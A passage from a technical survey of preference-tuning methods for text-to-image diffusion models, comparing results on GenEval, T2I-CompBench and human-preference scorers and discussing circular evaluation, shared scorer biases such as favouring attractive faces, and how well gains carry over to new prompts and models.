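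The losing images were largely unnecessary. When Kim and colleagues replaced each one with a noised, unrelated good image and kept the degraded prompt, the model still scored 0.489 on GenEval. On T2I-CompBench, this less demanding version scored slightly higher than the full one (0.384 against 0.382).

### Objects, attributes and relations

A model can only learn from the details that an altered caption changes, so counting, attributes and relations should improve when the altered captions cover them. The results are uneven across GenEval categories. In the table, DCPO is the hybrid method from *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models*.

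| GenEval category | SD 2.1 | SD 2.1, DCPO | SDXL | SDXL, image preferences | SDXL, BiDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Counting | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Colors | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Position | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Color of each of two objects | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Counting benefits most consistently from caption pairs. BiDPO clearly improved it, while training on image preferences alone made it much worse. BiDPO also made the model much better at including both requested objects. Object positioning barely improved and remained poor in every model.

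The results for attributes are harder to judge. BiDPO raised SDXL's color score on T2I-CompBench from 58.9 to 79.4 and its texture score from 53.1 to 71.4, but some of its training captions came from that benchmark. The paper calls these captions test prompts in one place and training prompts in another. On GenEval, the BiDPO model gave two objects the correct colors in 23% of cases, no more often than a model trained on image preferences alone, even though BiDPO's data included captions with swapped colors. It is therefore less certain that the model learned to match colors to objects in new kinds of prompts.

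Relations remain the weak point. BiDPO raised the spatial score on T2I-CompBench only from 21.2 to 23.4, although it raised the relation score on DPG-Bench from 80.5 to 85.0. Removing spatial alterations from TPO did not consistently lower its scores, and it raised three of four scores in a variant that labels captions singly instead of in pairs. The TPO researchers suspect that words like "left" are ambiguous when the viewpoint is unclear. Removing content alterations lowered the CLIP win rate by one to two points in both versions, close to what chance would produce on about 1,600 prompts.

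TPO trains only the denoising network and keeps the text encoder fixed, which may limit what it can learn. "A red ball and a blue cube" and "a blue ball and a red cube" contain the same words. If the encoder turns them into nearly the same vectors, the denoising network has little to distinguish them by.

### Visual quality

The altered captions seldom mention sharpness, lighting or good anatomy, yet reported appearance scores improved with all four methods. On Parti-Prompts, the model beat untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score for 73.5% of prompts after SFT and 79.0% after TPO. TPO also outperformed SFT on the other three prompt sets. BiDPO raised SDXL's average HPSv2 score from 30.2 to 32.9. GPT-4o rated images from DCPO's hybrid version more visually appealing than Diffusion-DPO's 66% of the time.

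These gains probably don't come from the caption contrast itself. Half of the caption loss is SFT on the true caption, and the training images, from DALL·E 3 for TPO and FLUX for BiDPO, were better than the tuned model's own. The BiDPO paper does not report an HPSv2 score for SFT on the same images. DCPO's result is not evidence about caption contrast, because its pairs still contain a better and a worse image.

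The Pick-a-Pic experiment with TPO supports this explanation. Trained with ordinary winners instead of DALL·E 3 images, TPO beat the untuned model on HPSv2 for 75.8% of the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, while plain SFT on Pick-a-Pic reached 84.2% in published results. On CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, TPO did better than SFT (62.6% against 61.2%), as one would expect. The comparison is rough because the SFT model came from another team.

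DDSPO provides the best test, because the reference model generated all the images and only the alteration varied. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| How the prompt was degraded | GenEval | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.425 | 26.88 | 21.11 |
| Random words removed | 0.505 | 27.28 | 21.36 |
| Rewritten to match the image less well | 0.485 | 27.25 | 21.36 |
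| Rewritten to be less attractive | 0.476 | 27.51 | 21.39 |

Every kind of alteration raised the appearance scores, even the one aimed only at how well the image matches the text. Stronger guidance may explain these gains, since Pick-a-Pic's users usually preferred images made with a higher guidance scale. An image can also score higher on HPSv2 and PickScore just by fitting its prompt better.

The further gain on HPSv2 came from rewriting prompts to describe a less attractive picture, which also lowered the GenEval score somewhat. Caption contrast can therefore improve appearance somewhat, especially when the altered words concern appearance. But these differences in automatic scores are small, and people may not notice them. A pair of images is still a more direct way to show the model faults that are hard to describe in a prompt, such as a slightly malformed hand.

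## How the methods are measured, and what carries over to new prompts

Most comparisons between preference-tuning methods rely on automatic scores, even when the same scorers labeled the preference pairs used for tuning. How much a higher score means depends on the scorer's own training data and on how closely its errors match the labeling errors in those pairs.

### The usual test

In a typical evaluation, the tuned and untuned models each generate an image for every prompt in a test set. Three common test sets are held-out user prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the 3,200 prompts of the HPSv2 benchmark, and the 1,632 Parti-Prompts, which Google researchers wrote to cover many subjects and kinds of difficulty. Up to five scorers then rate the images.

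Three of the scorers learned from people's comparisons: PickScore from Pick-a-Pic, HPSv2 from HPDv2 and ImageReward from ImageRewardDB. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), ImageReward builds on BLIP, another network that relates images to text. Plain CLIP learned only to match images with captions. The aesthetic predictor learned from people's ratings of images. It ignores the prompt, according to *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026).

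Liu and colleagues collected results from three papers showing the percentage of image pairs that each scorer ranked the same way people did. The last column comes from the editing site Picsart, where the measure of preference is how often other users reused an image.

| Scorer | ImageRewardDB | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | Picsart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.3 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 51.9 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 57.4 | 72.6 | 56.8 | 55.3 |
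| ImageReward | 65.1 | 70.6 | 61.1 | 60.5 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 67.4 | 59.4 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 62.6 |

HPSv2 and PickScore each outperform the other models on the dataset they were trained on. On HPDv2, the aesthetic predictor is more accurate than ImageReward even though it doesn't use the prompt, probably because many test pairs include an image from a weak generator. The Pick-a-Pic figures appear to be calculated with the tie rule that gives random guessing a score of 56.8%, so the aesthetic predictor does no better than chance there.

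Papers report average scores, win rates or both. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the tuned model's image scores higher. When Hu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their online method, Diff.-NPO, the model's average PickScore on Pick-a-Pic prompts rose from 20.68 to 21.48, and its win rate was 81.6%. PickScore is a Bradley-Terry model, and on its usual scale a lead of 0.80 means a 69% chance that a person would choose the higher-scoring image. The win rate looks more impressive because it counts every lead as a full win, however narrow.

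Human ratings are rarer and usually involve few people. For *ToPO*, 16 people compared images for 300 prompts without knowing which method had made each image. For *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, whose method is called APO, 40 people each judged 50 sets of images.

### When the labeler is also the judge

Diff.-NPO shows how an evaluation can become circular. During training, the model generates eight images for a prompt, and PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward each rank them. The image with the best average rank becomes the winner, and the one with the worst becomes the loser. The same five scorers are then used to evaluate the tuned model. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average win rate of 78.5% across the five.

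A simple model shows what such a figure can hide. Write a scorer's output as $s = q + b$, where $q$ is the quality that people would see and $b$ is the scorer's error. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, a pair with a score gap of $G$ has an expected quality gap of

$$G\,\frac{v_q}{v_q+v_b}$$

where $v_q$ and $v_b$ are the variances of quality and error among the candidate images. If the variances are equal, only half of the gap is real. The other half trains the generator toward whatever the scorer overrates, and the same scorer will later count both halves as improvement. A scorer with unrelated errors would register only the real half.

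Hu and colleagues also trained ordinary DPO on pairs from the same five scorers, and it averaged 74.8%. Both methods had the same access to the judges, so the lead of almost four points over DPO probably comes from the loss function, although a loss that exploits the scorers' errors more efficiently would also produce a lead. The comparison with SPIN (71.7%) and SePPO (75.6%) is less fair because those checkpoints came from other teams and hadn't been trained on these rankings.

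A tuned model may not improve under every scorer used to choose its training pairs. On Parti-Prompts, SDXL tuned with Diff.-NPO beat the original model on 86.7% of prompts under ImageReward but on only 45.8% under CLIP. When a program chooses pairs by averaging the scorers' ranks, the other four scorers can outweigh CLIP.

Evaluations in this field often share scorers or data with training. *Rethinking DPO-style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used six scorers as training rewards and reported results on the same six. FiFA selects its pairs with PickScore, which is also its main measure. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO doesn't use PickScore in training, but both were trained on data from Pick-a-Pic, so a high PickScore may partly reflect the habits of that site's users.

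An independent check needs a judge that didn't label the pairs and wasn't trained on them. Programs can judge some aspects of prompt following, such as counts and colors with GenEval's object detectors, or spelling with character recognition. For visual appeal, the best judges are people who took no part in the labeling. They should see images for new prompts in random order, without the methods' names.

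ToPO is a version of Diffusion-DPO that gives more weight to the image regions and noise levels where the reference model's errors on the two images in a pair differ most. On SDXL, its average PickScore was practically the same as Diffusion-DPO's (22.27 against 22.26), but people in a user study preferred its images in 63.3% of comparisons. If each prompt was judged once, the margin of error is between five and six points, so people saw a difference that the average PickScore didn't show.

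### Errors that scorers share

Judging with a scorer that didn't label the pairs helps only if the two scorers make different errors. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* shows that scorers often make similar errors on portraits. When the researchers edited faces to be more or less attractive, the correlation between edit strength and score was 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, but only 0.30 for ImageReward.

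This bias can override the prompt. In one experiment, researchers asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate network rated the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1. The average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. The experiment used no preference pairs, but pairs labeled by HPSv2.1 could teach a generator the same mistake.

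People share the bias. The researchers had 47 participants rank sets of four faces that were supposedly all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. When comparing two real photographs, participants tended to favor the face they found more attractive, even when told to judge image fidelity, and more strongly when asked for their aesthetic preference. Human raters can therefore repeat a scorer's mistake if they are asked a vague question about which image is better.

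Different scorers also give conflicting results. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) trained networks to pick promising starting noise before an image exists. On 100 test prompts, ImageReward scored the ordinary image higher than the one made from the selected noise more than half the time, so leaving out that scorer could have made the method look more successful.

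*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) found that general vision-language models, when used as judges, agreed with people most on whether the requested objects were present. They agreed less on style, visual flaws and aesthetics, which detectors can't check.

The standard scorers are also out of date. On MM-RewardBench2, PickScore agreed with people on only 58.6% of pairs. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* measured 51.0% for CLIP and 54.7% for HPSv2 on the same benchmark, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

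### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Four recent papers report scores for untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts. RDPO is the method of Wu, Huang and colleagues.

| Method under test | PickScore, untuned | ImageReward, untuned | Aesthetics, untuned | PickScore, best tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDPO | 19.60 | 0.14 | 5.28 | 20.27 |
| ToPO | 20.54 | 0.07 | 5.33 | 21.54 |
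| Diff.-NPO | 20.68 | 0.05 | 5.51 | 21.48 |
| APO | 21.01 | 0.25 | 5.33 | 21.96 |

The untuned model's PickScore varies by 1.4 points across the four papers, while Diffusion-DPO raised it by only 0.4 in ToPO's tests. The best model in the RDPO paper scores lower than the untuned model in the other three. Differences in test prompts, random seeds and generation settings probably explain these gaps. For example, the RDPO team used 20 denoising steps, the ToPO team 30 and the APO team 50. HPSv2 scores are also hard to compare across papers because the scorer has two versions that give different numbers.

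Comparisons within a paper can mislead too, especially when the competing models are released checkpoints. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO reached an ImageReward score of 0.812, against 0.250 for the released Diffusion-DPO model. But ToPO started from a model that already scored 0.642 after SFT on the Pick-a-Pic winners, so about 70% of its lead existed before ToPO training began.

The ToPO paper also includes a fairer test, in which both methods were trained from the same checkpoint, with the same data order, for 500 updates and with three random seeds. On SDXL, ToPO still led on HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIP, but it fell slightly behind on PickScore (22.25 against 22.29), where it had narrowly led before.

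On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO led on all five measures. However, the Diffusion-DPO runs ended with an average ImageReward score of 0.250, far below the 0.642 of the checkpoint they supposedly started from. Either 500 updates undid most of the SFT, or the runs were less alike than the paper describes.

In repeated runs with identical settings, PickScore varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.06, so two single runs can easily differ by 0.1. Diffusion-RPO's PickScore leads over Diffusion-DPO were only 0.03 to 0.09, so they could be due to chance.

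Differences in training add to the uncertainty. APO trained for 900 updates, while standard Diffusion-DPO uses about 2,000. APO also set $\beta$ to 500 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 800 on SDXL, while ToPO used 2,000 for its own Diffusion-DPO runs. On SDXL, APO trained only a small set of added weights. APO chose these settings for its own method but loaded official weights for several competitors, so the result depends on the tuning effort as well as the method.

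Most comparisons also use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, partly because checkpoints for many methods already exist. Both models are old, and a large gain on a weak model may nearly vanish on a better one, as happened with the gradient repair by Fu and colleagues.

### Experiments that change only the pairs

To measure the effect of the pairs themselves, an experiment has to hold the model, loss and training budget fixed. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) comes close to this when comparing labelers, though its task is inpainting, not generating whole images from text. It used DPO to tune two models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, on pairs labeled by different reward models, by an ensemble of reward models, or at random. It then evaluated the results with public scorers and GPT-4. Most reward models' labels worked better than random ones, and the advantage was clearest in GPT-4's judgments.

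*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a later version of the study, counts how often each labeler's labels produced the best or second-best model. With FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2's labels did so in 9 of 12 evaluations by public scorers, and GPT-4's evaluation gave similar results. With BrushNet, they did so in 4 of 12, and GPT-4 rated the resulting model well below the one trained on PickScore's labels. The researchers suspect that HPSv2 shares biases with many other scorers, which would make HPSv2's labels look better than they are.

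The ensemble's labels ranked first or second in 11 of 12 evaluations with BrushNet and 7 of 12 with FLUX.1 Fill. These counts are probably partly circular, because scorers in the ensemble were also used as judges. GPT-4 ranked the ensemble first or second in 3 of 4 evaluations. This evidence is more independent, but the sample is very small.

Most experiments on preference pairs for text-to-image models have varied one decision at a time. Karthik and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones, and Reddy and colleagues replaced matched backgrounds with different ones. The BiDPO ablation comes closest to a direct comparison of image preferences with caption preferences. No published experiment seems to compare same-prompt, cross-prompt, caption and visually matched pairs under the same training procedure.

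### What carries over

Preference tuning can generalize to new prompts, new subjects and styles, other generators, or other people's preferences, but success with one doesn't guarantee success with the others.

Researchers have tested new prompts most often. D-Fusion, for example, improved results on held-out prompts that followed its training templates. The ToPO paper's scores allow a broader test, because both ToPO and Diffusion-DPO were trained on Pick-a-Pic and the other two prompt sets come from outside it. The table shows differences in average ImageReward.

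| Comparison | Pick-a-Pic | Parti-Prompts | HPSv2 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO over untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.24 |
| Diffusion-DPO over untuned SDXL | +0.19 | +0.28 | +0.19 |
| ToPO over Diffusion-DPO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | +0.56 | +0.47 | +0.56 |
| ToPO over Diffusion-DPO, SDXL | +0.10 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

Diffusion-DPO's gains over the untuned models carried over to both other prompt sets. ToPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO carried over on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but disappeared on SDXL. The benefit of preference tuning therefore seems more likely to carry over to new prompts than the ranking of methods on one prompt set.

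There is less evidence on new subjects and styles. The measure for style alignment can't test this because it uses prompts and images from the training set. RealAlign provides some evidence, since training on photographs also improved anime and concept art in a small user study.

General preference pairs don't improve every skill. In the ToPO team's tests, Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's color score on T2I-CompBench from 62.8 to 71.8, but its color score on GenEval fell slightly, from 87.2 to 86.4. T2I-CompBench's color prompts describe several objects, each with its own color, while GenEval's describe one colored object, which SDXL already drew well. SDXL's GenEval position score also fell, from 12.8 to 10.8.

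Tuning can also make a model's output less varied. In the attractive-faces study, the faces Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated became noticeably younger and more female after it was tuned directly on HPSv2.1 scores. That method uses no preference pairs, but the result shows how a scorer's bias toward certain traits can affect images even when the prompt doesn't mention those traits.

Whether preference pairs work for a newer model depends largely on the quality of the images in them. Training on Pick-a-Pic raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's PickScore but lowered its image quality by another measure, whereas training on Syn-Pic's newer images improved both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Liu and colleagues warn that most public preference datasets contain images from Stable Diffusion variants and may not work well for other generators.

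The scorers have similar trouble with newer models. In one example from the attractive-faces study, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew an attractive face with visible flaws, and GPT-Image-2, released four years later, drew an unattractive face, as prompted. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the older model's image higher.

Least is known about how well the results carry over to people other than the annotators. PickScore's accuracy falls from 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic to 62.6% on the Picsart data, which hints that the results carry over less well to other people. But the Picsart data is based on which images people reused, which isn't quite the same as which they preferred.

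*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) tested the question more directly with three disability organizations, two in Kenya representing people with vision impairments and people of short stature, and one representing little people in the United States. Each organization had defined how its community wants to appear in images. For blind people in Kenya, this meant correct braille displays and scenes of blind students in education and careers. A representative of each community rated images from three generators on a scale from 1 to 5, with a target of 300 images per community.

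Widely used text-to-image metrics matched these ratings significantly less well than scorers the researchers trained for each community. The study relied on one representative per community and tested scorers rather than preference-tuned generators, so it doesn't show whether ordinary preference pairs make such images better or worse. The representatives found it hard to compare images that failed in different ways, so the researchers collected individual ratings instead, which suggests a limit to pairs as a format.
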